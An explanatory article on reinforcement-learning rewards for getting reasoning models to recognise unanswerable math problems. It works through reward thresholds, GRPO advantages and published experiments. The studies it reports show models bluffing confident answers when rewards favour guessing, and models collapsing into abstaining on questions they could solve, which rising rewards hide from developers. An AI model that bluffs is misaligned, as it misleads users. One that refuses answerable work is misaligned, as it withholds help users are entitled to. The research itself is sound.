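# Reinforcement learning rewards for recognizing unanswerable and ill-posed problems

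## Unanswerable problems and how reinforcement learning scores answers

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it gives an answer. Much of that training is reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model attempts a problem, a checker compares the final answer with a key, and the training makes matching answers more likely. Because this method requires a key, the problems ordinarily all have answers, and the model earns nothing for pointing out that a problem is flawed. From 2025 on, several research groups added problems without a valid answer to the training and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. The difficulty is doing this without also teaching the model to give up on problems it could have solved.

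A contest problem from 1982 shows what a flaw can look like. Someone writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some last number on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers with an average of 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. *1982 AMC 12 Problem 28*, on the contest-preparation site LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, gives the solution. Erasing one number moves the average only slightly, so the last number must be 69 or 70. The average equals 602/17 and the remaining numbers add up to a whole number, so their count must be a multiple of 17. The last number is therefore 69, with 68 numbers remaining. The numbers from 1 to 69 add up to 2,415 and the remaining ones to 2,408, so the erased number is 7.

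Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, print a twin of this problem that lacks one fact, namely that the numbers begin with 1. The multiple of 17 still has to hold, so 17, 34, 51 or 68 numbers remain. (It cannot be 85, since even the 85 smallest positive whole numbers average 43.) Each of these counts allows exactly one starting number, which gives four boards:

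| Numbers on the board | How many | Missing number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 69 | 69 | 7 |
| 10 to 61 | 52 | 40 |
| 18 to 52 | 35 | 21 |
| 27 to 44 | 18 | 37 |

Song and colleagues show two responses to the twin. A model with ordinary training assumed that the board held 18 numbers and answered 37. After training that included flawed problems, the same model answered "I don't know" because infinitely many combinations fit. Its reason is wrong, since only four do, but "I don't know" is the right answer. The answer 37 satisfies every condition in the problem, so it can't be called false. But 7, 21 and 40 also satisfy the conditions, and the model picked 37 by making an assumption that the problem does not contain.

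### Counting the answers

This suggests defining answerability by counting answers. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) write $\mathcal{F}(c,q)$ for the set of answers that a context $c$ supports for a question $q$. The question is answerable if this set has exactly one member, and unanswerable if it has none or more than one. They call unanswerable problems "under-specified", a slightly awkward term for problems with no answer. The definition counts answers rather than solutions, so "find all $x$ with $x^2 = 4$" has a single answer consisting of two solutions.

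Whether a problem counts as unanswerable also depends on the form of the question. The 1982 contest was multiple choice, and its fifth choice, "can not be determined", was wrong for the original problem. If the contest had printed the twin with the same five choices, that choice would have been correct, and the twin would have been an ordinary answerable question. The training problems at issue have no such choice, so the model has to give a kind of answer the question doesn't ask for in order to say that something is wrong.

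A missing-premise problem, such as the blackboard twin, lacks a fact that would fix the answer. An ambiguous problem includes that information but states it too loosely. If the board begins with "some number below 20", the answer could be 7, 21 or 40. But loose wording does not always make a problem ambiguous. If the board begins with "some one-digit number", only the board from 1 to 69 fits, and the answer is again 7. A reader or model that declined to answer this version because it sounds vague would be making a mistake.

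In a contradictory problem, the conditions cannot all hold. If the board again begins with 1 but the average is changed to 35 7/19, the last number must still be 69 or 70. That leaves 68 or 69 numbers, and since neither count is a multiple of 19, no board fits. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) train on problems of this kind, including mazes in which an obstacle blocks a junction that every route to the exit must pass through.

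These kinds of problem take different work to recognize, so results for one kind may not hold for another. Two valid answers are enough to show that a problem has too many, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every candidate, which can take a long search for a maze or a large graph. A model could well become good at noticing missing facts and remain poor at this search.

### Two neighbours of abstention

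Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, for instance by writing "I don't know" or "unsolvable". A model may have reason to abstain even when a problem is sound. The original blackboard problem has an answer, but a weak model may fail to find it because of its limited capability. Peng and colleagues treat capability limits and flaws in the problem as independent, since a flawed problem can be easy or hard to recognize as flawed, just as a sound one can be easy or hard to solve. They therefore train the model to use one response for "this problem is unsolvable" and another for "this is beyond my capabilities". Song and colleagues use a single phrase, "I don't know", which fits either case.

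Other work deals only with capability limits. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) studies whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to stop when its reasoning is unlikely to succeed, so the model should abstain on problems beyond its current competence. Learning this does not necessarily make a model better at spotting flawed premises. In one experiment in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with rewards for stating its confidence accurately, and used a second language model to sort its abstentions. Under one of these rewards, the model abstained on 99.9% of problems but implied that the problem was unanswerable on only 0.2%. A high rate of "I don't know" may therefore have nothing to do with flaws in the problems.

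A safety refusal is different again because the model declines to give an answer that could do harm, even if the answer is a good one. Developers tend to train this behavior with separate methods. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on its reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes using a fixed rule to check mathematical answers. For safety, it trained another model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Song and colleagues, among others, write "refusal" when they mean abstention, which can easily mislead readers.

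### From a sampled answer to an update

Reinforcement finetuning is further training of a language model with rewards that a program can check. At each step, the program draws a batch of problems and has the model write several responses to each, with some randomness so that the responses differ. The model is instructed to put its final answer in a fixed place, usually a box, and the program extracts the answer and compares it with the answer key. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that used reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 responses per problem. It also gave a second reward for keeping to the required format.

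The correctness reward depends only on the boxed answer, so a response with a bad argument and the right number in the box gets 1. The reasoning isn't scored on unanswerable problems either. Song and colleagues give 1 for "I don't know" in the box and 0 for anything else, so the response that spoke of infinitely many combinations would earn full marks. They also add an instruction to every problem, including solvable ones, to reply this way if the model doesn't know the answer. If only the flawed problems had the instruction, it would give them away.

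How large the adjustment is for each response depends on the algorithm. The raw reward is a poor guide, since a 1 on a problem that the model always solves carries no news. Both of the common algorithms therefore work with an advantage, the amount by which a response did better or worse than expected. They differ in where the expectation comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Song and colleagues use, trains a second model to predict the reward. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the journal version of DeepSeek-AI's paper, this second model is usually about as large as the first, and it has a hard task, because a long chain of reasoning may later revise what the model wrote early on. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Gu and colleagues and Peng and colleagues use, does without the predictor.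 It compares each response with the others to the same problem. If the $G$ responses in a group have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. Both algorithms also limit how far a single update can move the model.

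Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other, and 4 of 16 responses to a solvable problem are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. An "I don't know" also gets −0.58, so the update discourages an honest abstention as strongly as a wrong answer.

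When all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator in the formula is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains that if all or none of the responses succeed, the problem contributes nothing to the update, apart from a separate term that some versions include to keep the model close to an earlier copy of itself. A model that gives a number in all 16 responses to the blackboard twin gets 16 zeros, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. At least one response has to abstain before the model can learn from the problem that abstaining is rewarded. PPO can still update the model when all the rewards are zero, because its predicted reward need not be exactly zero, but it too can only reinforce an abstention that the model has produced. Some researchers therefore finetune the model briefly on example responses before reinforcement learning starts.

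### Measuring the gain and the cost

Describing the outcome takes at least three numbers. Accuracy is the share of solvable problems that the model answers correctly. The abstention rate is the share of unanswerable problems on which it abstains. The false abstention rate is the share of solvable problems on which it abstains. Accuracy counts both false abstentions and wrong answers as failures, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model is abstaining more often or has become worse at mathematics. Gu and colleagues report an "answer rate" on well-defined questions, and subtracting it from 100% gives the false abstention rate.

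Take a test with 100 solvable and 100 unanswerable problems, and a model that can solve 70 of the solvable ones if it tries them all. The figures are invented, and show what different habits of abstaining would do to its scores:

| Behavior | Accuracy | Abstention rate | False abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstains on a random half of each set | 35% | 50% | 50% |
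| Abstains on 80 flawed problems and 5 solvable ones | 67% | 80% | 5% |

The model that always abstains has a perfect abstention rate but is useless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model whose only output is "I don't know" also makes no errors. We can detect the problem by comparing the model's abstention rate with its false abstention rate, because the two are equal. They are also equal for the model that abstains at random. The last row is the only one where abstention is related to whether the problem is flawed.

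Training can produce something very close to the second row. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a model on grade-school word problems with a reward of 1 for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a heavy penalty, the trained model abstained on at least 99% of 500 new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

Averaging does not remove the difficulty. Peng and colleagues report accuracy on solvable problems, the detection rate on unsolvable ones and the mean of the two. A program that always printed "unsolvable" would have a mean of 50%, higher than the 41.1% that Qwen3-4B has before their training. Even the separate figures can be ambiguous. On their easy mazes, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, also before training, detects 85.6% of the unsolvable ones but solves 0.0% of the solvable ones. It may have called the solvable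 mazes impossible too, or tried them and found wrong routes. Accuracy and detection are the same in both cases, so the false abstention rate is needed to tell them apart.

Studies also differ in what they count as abstaining. Song and colleagues require the exact words "I don't know" in the box. A response that boxes "not enough information" fails this test, although a human reader would accept it, so the measured abstention rate partly depends on whether the model follows the instruction about wording. Gu and colleagues instead have a language model judge whether the response avoids committing to an unsupported answer. This method accepts more phrasings, but the judge can make mistakes. Abstention rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

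## What the reward arithmetic predicts

Under the ordinary reward, "I don't know" earns 0, while the expected reward of a guess equals the model's chance of being right. A guess with one chance in a thousand therefore earns more on average than abstaining, and a guess with no chance earns the same.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai and three co-authors give the general form of this argument. They compare language models to students taking an exam that awards one point for a right answer and none for a blank. Students who want the highest score should answer every question, bluffing when they don't know. They then imagine Model A, which signals uncertainty correctly and never makes anything up, and Model B, which is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B scores higher. They criticize the benchmarks developers use to compare models,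 most of which are graded this way, but the arithmetic is the same for a training reward. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that accuracy-based evaluation rewards unwarranted guessing.

Their usual example is a researcher's birthday, which has an answer that the model doesn't know. Ordinary training contains no unanswerable problems, so it never directly punishes the model for abstaining on them. The model can start abstaining less on them only if it carries over a habit learned on solvable problems.

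### The threshold for abstaining

Suppose the training now includes unanswerable problems, with a reward of 1 for abstaining on them and 0 for anything else. The model can't be certain which kind of problem it has. Let $p$ be its belief that the problem is unanswerable, $e$ its chance of solving the problem if there is an answer, and $c$ the penalty for a false abstention. Answering earns $(1-p)e$ on average, and abstaining earns $p-(1-p)c$. Abstaining is the better choice when

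$$p-(1-p)c > (1-p)e \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} > e+c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{e+c}{1+e+c}.$$

The middle form is the easiest to remember. Abstaining has the higher expected reward when the odds that the problem is unanswerable exceed $e+c$. The table gives this threshold as a probability.

| Penalty for false abstention | Weak solver ($e=0.1$) | Strong solver ($e=0.7$) |
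|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Peng and colleagues derive the values 0.09 and 0.375 to justify their penalty of 0.5. Without it, they argue, a weak model would attempt a problem only when more than 91% sure that it was solvable, and training would end with the model rejecting every problem. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow for a model that can tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Such a model has a $p$ near 0 on solvable problems and attempts them under either threshold. In their runs, Qwen3-4B trained without the penalty still solved 60.6% of the solvable test problems.

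The argument is stronger for a model that can't tell answerable and unanswerable problems apart at all. For that model $p$ is the same on every problem and equals the mixing ratio, the share of training problems that are unanswerable, so its best policy is to abstain either always or never. Peng and colleagues train on 637 problems, of which 289 are unsolvable, a mixing ratio of 0.45. Before training, Qwen3-4B solves 43.4% of their solvable test problems. Taking that as $e$, the threshold is 0.30 without the penalty and 0.48 with it, so the penalty is just enough to make answering everything better than rejecting everything. With the $e$ of 0.1 from their appendix, the threshold with the penalty is only 0.375, and rejecting everything is still better. Lowering the mixing ratio also favors answering everything. If one problem in ten is unanswerable, the odds are 1 to 9, and rejecting everything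 is the better policy only if $e+c$ is below 0.11.

With no penalty, a model that maximizes its reward needs far less evidence of a flaw to abstain on a hard problem than on an easy one, so it will call hard problems unanswerable too often. A penalty of 1 narrows the gap between the table's two columns from 0.32 to 0.11, but it also discourages correct abstentions. Suppose a model has found 37 as the answer to the blackboard twin and checked it against every condition. If the problem were sound, 37 would almost certainly be right, so $e$ is close to 1. The model should then abstain only if $p$ exceeds 0.5 without a penalty, or 0.67 with a penalty of 1.

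This derivation treats $p$ and $e$ as fixed, but a reasoning model forms both as it works. A long failed search, for example, should raise $p$ and lower $e$. The derivation also assumes that the labels are correct. Most importantly, the reward sets only the cut-off. The number of solvable problems the model gives up for each flawed one it catches depends on how well its $p$ separates solvable problems from flawed ones, and the model has to learn this separation from the data.

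### Abstentions that the model never samples

Training may not find the best policy, because GRPO can reinforce abstention on an unanswerable problem only if at least one response in the group abstains. If the model abstains with probability $q$, the probability that a group of $G$ responses includes an abstention is $1-(1-q)^G$. With eight responses, this is 7.7% for $q=0.01$ and 83.2% for $q=0.2$, so at the lower rate about 12 groups in 13 can't reinforce abstention.

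When an abstention appears among seven wrong answers, its advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about +2.65. These updates are strong but rare, and each one raises $q$, which makes the next more likely. Learning could therefore be very slow for a long time and then speed up.

Warm-up finetuning shortens the wait by raising $q$. An increase from 0.01 to 0.2 makes nearly eleven times as many groups useful, even if the model can't yet tell when to abstain. But too much warm-up leaves too few attempted answers. A model that abstains 99% of the time attempts an answer in only 7.7% of groups of eight. If all eight responses to a solvable problem are abstentions, they earn the same penalty and the model again learns nothing from GRPO.

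PPO also needs sampled abstentions, so warm-up should help it too. Without them, PPO can still make a wrong number less likely, but the lost probability may well go to other wrong numbers. Even this effect disappears once its value model learns to predict a reward of 0.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, ran into this problem with Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small IBM model, on MATH, a set of competition problems. They used GRPO with eight responses per problem and told the model to box "I Don't Know" unless it was certain. Before training, it did so on 0.03% of problems, which means only about one group in 400 contained an abstention. After reinforcement learning alone, the rate was 0%. In another run, they first finetuned the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, this model abstained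 on 39% of problems. Its reward for abstaining was lower (−0.5, against −0.25), so the reward can't explain the higher rate.

All MATH problems have answers, so every one of these abstentions is false. The result supports the exploration argument but does not show whether the model can recognize flawed problems. Warm-up also lowered accuracy, with the model answering 35% of the problems correctly, compared with 66% after reinforcement learning alone.

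The starting rate doesn't have to be high. Before Peng and colleagues trained it, Qwen3-4B detected 6.5% of the impossible puzzles in Hitori, a game of blacking out repeated numbers in a grid. If the rate were the same on every puzzle, a group of eight responses would contain at least one detection 42% of the time. If the detections came from a few easy puzzles, the average chance across all the puzzles would be lower.

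### Rewards aimed at capability limits

Other rewards are meant to stop a model from answering when it is likely to be wrong, whatever the reason. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and trains with GRPO. Unlike the ordinary reward, this reward gives an abstention a larger advantage than a wrong answer in the same group. In a group of eight with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the mean reward is −0.375, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. With five correct answers and two wrong ones, the mean is +0.375, so the abstention is below average and becomes less likely.

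More generally, let the penalty for a wrong answer be $L$. A model that is right with probability $a$ has an expected reward of $a-(1-a)L$ if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering has the higher expected reward when $a$ is above $L/(1+L)$. This threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for 3 and 0.9 for 9. Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, proposed choosing the penalty according to the confidence that the situation requires.

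These rewards also favor abstention on unanswerable problems, because any number given counts as wrong. But they don't distinguish flawed problems from hard ones. In the earlier notation, the chance of being right is $(1-p)e$. With a penalty of 1, the strong solver should answer only if $p$ is below 0.29. The weak solver should never answer, even when it is certain the problem is sound. Under the reward for recognizing unanswerable problems, the same weak solver should attempt every problem it knows to be sound.

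Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that the reward in *TruthRL* fixes the threshold at 0.5 regardless of question difficulty. They propose a reward of $1-2a$ for abstaining, with $a$ estimated from the attempts in the group. But abstaining then has the higher expected reward when $1-2a > 2a-1$, which again means when $a$ is below 0.5. As a reward, their formula therefore leaves the threshold unchanged and doubles the difference between the two choices. (In the final method, they add this term to the advantage of abstentions to avoid changing the advantages of correct answers.) The formula doesn't help with exploration either, because it changes nothing in a group without abstentions.

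Peng and colleagues include a separate response for problems beyond the model's ability. Its reward is proportional to $\tau-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of correct responses in the group and $\tau$ is a target, so giving up earns a positive reward only when the model does worse than the target. They raise $\tau$ toward 1 during training because they argue that an improving model would overtake a fixed target and then never benefit from giving up. This holds if $\beta$ is an average over many problems. But their formula measures $\beta$ separately for each problem, so it stays low on problems the model still fails, and giving up can still earn a positive reward there.

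### How closely training follows the threshold

The experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* in which a heavy penalty led to almost total abstention was part of a test of Chow's rule. The test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and word problems from GSM8K, all of which have answers. Before training, 70.1% of the answers the model gave on a sample of 2,000 training problems were correct. If its accuracy stayed there, the critical penalty would be $0.701/0.299$, or 2.34, and above that, abstaining on everything would earn more reward than answering everything. The authors trained the model for 100 steps with penalties above and below this value, then tested it on new problems, on which it had abstained 2% of the time before training.

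| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Runs | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 2 | at least 99% |

The run with a penalty of 2.9 is the exception. The model was predicted to stop answering, but it continued because training also improved its mathematics, and within 40 steps its accuracy on the problems it answered had passed 75%. The race in the paper's title is between getting better at answering and giving up on it. At a penalty of 9.4, the two models reached accuracies of 80% and 77%, too far below the 90% they needed, and they stopped answering between steps 40 and 80. The critical penalty calculated in advance is therefore a good but inexact guide, and only one run on each side was close to it.

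Chow's rule applies to each problem separately, but the trained models did not follow it that way. Under the lower penalties, they still answered most of the problems on which their accuracy had been too low for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining. Under the highest, they abstained even on problems they had always solved. Their average accuracy seems to have influenced whether they answered much more than their accuracy on the individual problem.

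The results of Jha and colleagues on medical multiple-choice questions fit this pattern. They kept the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know", which they added as a fifth option. Without that option, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct answered 67.5% correctly.

| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
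|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite switches from mostly answering to mostly abstaining right when the required accuracy exceeds its average accuracy. Qwen's average accuracy is above all four requirements, and it never abstains on more than half the questions. The test had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough.

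Other experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* suggest why the models' verdicts on sound and flawed problems shift together. Two code models had to judge whether a Python function was correct or buggy, a task similar to deciding whether a problem is flawed. A verdict of "buggy" earned its reward only with an input on which the function failed. The verdict on either kind of program shifted about as much after a training update on the other kind as after one on the same kind, with ratios from 0.89 to 1.08. When an attempt to prove a bug earned three times as much on average as the verdict "correct", the share of correct programs that the models called correct fell from 80% to 45% in one model and from 74% to 52% in the other.

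These experiments did not test whether abstention in mathematics is coupled in the same way. If it is, ordinary training on solvable problems would lower abstention on unanswerable ones, and a large reward for abstaining on unanswerable problems would produce false abstentions on solvable ones.

### Abstention collapse

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a penalty for wrong answers can drive a model to abstain on everything, including questions it answers reliably. The proof assumes that answering every question loses points on average, that abstention is a separate action the model chooses during training, and that this choice depends on parameters shared between questions. If every question had its own parameter, the model would approach Chow's rule instead.

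The mechanism is simple. Let $s$ be the probability that the model answers, and $v$ the log-odds of answering. A small change in $v$ changes $s$ at the rate $s(1-s)$, so the reward's push on $v$ is

$$s(1-s)\,[a-(1-a)L].$$

The term that keeps the model close to its starting copy, where a setup includes one, may not prevent a collapse, because its gradient with respect to $v$ contains the same factor $s(1-s)$. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. If losses on hard questions push the shared parameters toward abstaining, the gradients that could restore answering shrink as the model answers less often. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero because a model that rarely answers is rarely wrong, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

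Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 new easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions stopped the model from answering the easy ones. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

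In these experiments the model chose between answering and abstaining with its first word, before any reasoning. The experiments did not include abstentions in free text, and a reasoning model usually decides after working on the problem. The proof also assumes that abstaining always earns 0, whereas training with unanswerable problems rewards some abstentions and may penalize others. In that setting, the losing-on-average condition would correspond to a mixing ratio above the threshold derived earlier.

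The result doesn't contradict *TruthRL*, which reduced wrong answers without runaway abstention. Che and colleagues point out that its penalty for a wrong answer is only 1 and that its training questions may have been easy enough for answering to gain points on average. Runaway abstention may also be less likely in mathematics than in trivia, because practice can raise accuracy on word problems, as it did in one run, but is unlikely to supply a missing fact.

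Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The reward combines correctness with the Brier score, which is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The user or developer then discards answers below a chosen confidence. With this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered about 80% of questions after the cut-off, up from 47%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The remedy is incomplete for unanswerable problems because low confidence can mean either that the problem is flawed or that it is merely hard.

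Che and colleagues also show that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If one response in a group of eight answers wrongly and the rest abstain, its advantage is $-\sqrt{7}$ whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the penalty's scale. When answers are this rare, the threshold moves to 0.5 regardless of the intended threshold. (The runs in *Honesty Is a Race* left out the division.) The same happens with the penalty for false abstention. In a group with seven wrong numbers and one "unsolvable" on a solvable problem, the false abstention gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{7}$ for any penalty above zero. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and false abstentions together, so under GRPO the difference between a penalty of 0.5 and one of 1 may be smaller than expected from the threshold table.

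## Comparisons of models before and after ordinary training

Researchers can test whether habits from solvable problems carry over to unanswerable ones by measuring a model's abstention rate before and after training it on solvable problems alone. Song and colleagues did this in May 2025 and found that the rate dropped, an effect they named the "hallucination tax".

The researchers trained four small open models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. Two were already finetuned to follow instructions (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), and two were base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B). They then tested each model on three sets of unanswerable questions, which were 600 word problems from the human-labeled collection UMWP, 246 altered competition problems from their own dataset, SUM, and 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located.

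Abstention fell in all four models on all three sets. On the 600 UMWP problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8%, a change far too big to be sampling noise. After training, nine of the twelve rates were 2% or lower, and the highest was 16%.

However, most of these models already had low abstention rates before the training, averaging between 0% and 20% across the test sets. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of more than 80%, is relative, so a drop from 5% to 1% would count as an 80% reduction.

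The setup may also have made the drop steeper. In a run with only solvable problems, a model that followed Song and colleagues' instruction to box "I don't know" always scored 0. The training therefore discouraged the exact phrase that the test, which used the same instruction, later counted. A model trained without the instruction would have had fewer chances to unlearn the phrase.

The drop is also harder to interpret because the paper reports accuracy on solvable problems but not false abstention, so some of the lost abstentions may have been indiscriminate. The paper also gives two different figures for Llama. The results table shows it abstaining on at most 1% of any set after ordinary training, while the discussion of mixing ratios puts the rate at around 20–25% with no unanswerable data. The figures may come from different points in training, but that would matter a good deal for the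 size of the tax.

### Reasoning models and their instruction-tuned versions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025) tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack context or are unclear about what the user wants. Others have a false premise, a subjective answer, an answer that nobody knows, or one that may have changed since the model's training. For mathematics and science, the researchers included UMWP and took questions from three well-known tests, deleting everything before the final question.

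A model judge, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, classified each response as an abstention or not. It counted "I don't know", a request for clarification, or an answer with enough caveats as an abstention, and it matched human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt also included the label for whether the question called for abstention. This could have influenced borderline verdicts, though it should affect two compared models about equally.

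The main result concerns two reasoning models and the instruction-tuned models they came from.

| Instruction-tuned model | Abstention rate | Reasoning version | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 66% | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 71% | s1.1 32B | 43% |

The paper's 24% figure is the average drop in abstention across two pairs of models, in percentage points. Relative to their starting levels, the models lost 30% and 39%. Abstention also fell on the mathematics and science sets. Llama 3.3 already answered more than 97% of the well-posed grade-school problems correctly, so on that set the reasoning version abstained less without gaining any accuracy.

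Neither reasoning model went through reinforcement learning itself, although this result is often cited as evidence about it. DeepSeek finetuned Llama on reasoning written by its larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the developers of s1.1 also used written examples. Both models could have learned from those examples to always give an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also capped the reasoning at about 4,000 tokens and then forced an answer. For s1.1, they inserted the words "Final Answer" at that point, which may well have encouraged a definite answer.

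As s1.1's reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of flawed word problems and fell on UMWP. OpenAI's o1 showed no such trend. On science questions with the context deleted, it abstained 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

The same paper contains a cleaner test of reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI released copies of its Tülu 3 models after each stage of training, the last of which was PPO with checkable rewards. During that stage, average abstention fell from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a degradation, but another run could easily have moved the figures by as much in the other direction. Accuracy rose by only one point in the smaller model and not at all in the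 larger. Because the stage changed these models very little, it was a weak test of what heavier training would do.

In September 2026, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues) compared the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of six models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters. The test set had 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which contains grade-school problems with one fact removed. The prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to abstain if so, and a model judge scored the responses.

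The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, an effect that came from four of the six pairs. The reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining. The gap between answering and abstaining was wider in the reasoning models by 1.67 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 1.54 to 1.80).

That effect is large and precise, but it is a change in the gap between accuracy on answerable questions and abstention on unanswerable ones. Suppose an instruction-tuned model answers 70% of the answerable questions correctly and abstains on 70% of the unanswerable ones. If reasoning training raised its accuracy to 92.5% and left abstention unchanged, the gap would widen by about 1.67 in log-odds. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the gap to the reasoning training, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate lost abstention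 from better answering, and the two versions of a model may differ in more than one stage of training.

### Results that go the other way

As controls for their method, Peng and colleagues trained models only on solvable puzzles and mathematics problems. The table gives the results after 120 steps, averaged over seven test sets.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Detection before | Detection after |
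|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Distill | 15.9% | 39.6% | 34.6% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.4% | 57.7% | 38.8% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.0% | 22.2% | 41.7% | 68.8% |

The hallucination tax was extreme in the Llama model, but the two Qwen3 models became much more likely to recognize an unsolvable problem, even though they had not trained on any.

At least part of the rise is real. In Game24, where the task is to make 24 from several numbers using arithmetic, Qwen3-4B's detection of impossible sets rose from 17% to 92%. It still solved 83% of the possible sets, so it can't have called more than 17% of those unsolvable. Better search may explain this, because a model that tries combinations more systematically can better judge when none works. The smaller model's rise on the easy mazes, from 85.6% to 93.6%, is less convincing because it still solved almost none of the solvable ones.

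These runs were probably not ordinary training, though, because they seem to have kept the reward for admitting that a problem is beyond the model's ability. Peng and colleagues attribute two of Qwen3-1.7B's scores, an average of 45.5% and a giving-up rate of 10.58%, to the target in that reward, and both scores come from the run without unsolvable data. Wrong answers and calling a solvable problem unsolvable both earned 0, while giving up could earn more. The Qwen3 results therefore don't show that a reward for correct answers alone improves detection.

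The Llama result is harder to dismiss. The model's detection fell sharply even though its training, if it used the same reward, sometimes rewarded giving up. The share of problems it labeled as beyond its ability also fell, from 34.5% to 3.0%.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a different kind of exception in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*. Their paper is about training models to ask for a missing fact, but one baseline is plain PPO on solvable problems. They scored abstention for Qwen3-8B in two ways.

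| Test set | Score | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP | "I don't know" score | 72.57 | 74.11 |
| UMWP | Behavior Score | 33.53 | 8.84 |
| SUM | "I don't know" score | 45.77 | 52.11 |
| SUM | Behavior Score | 20.51 | 9.41 |

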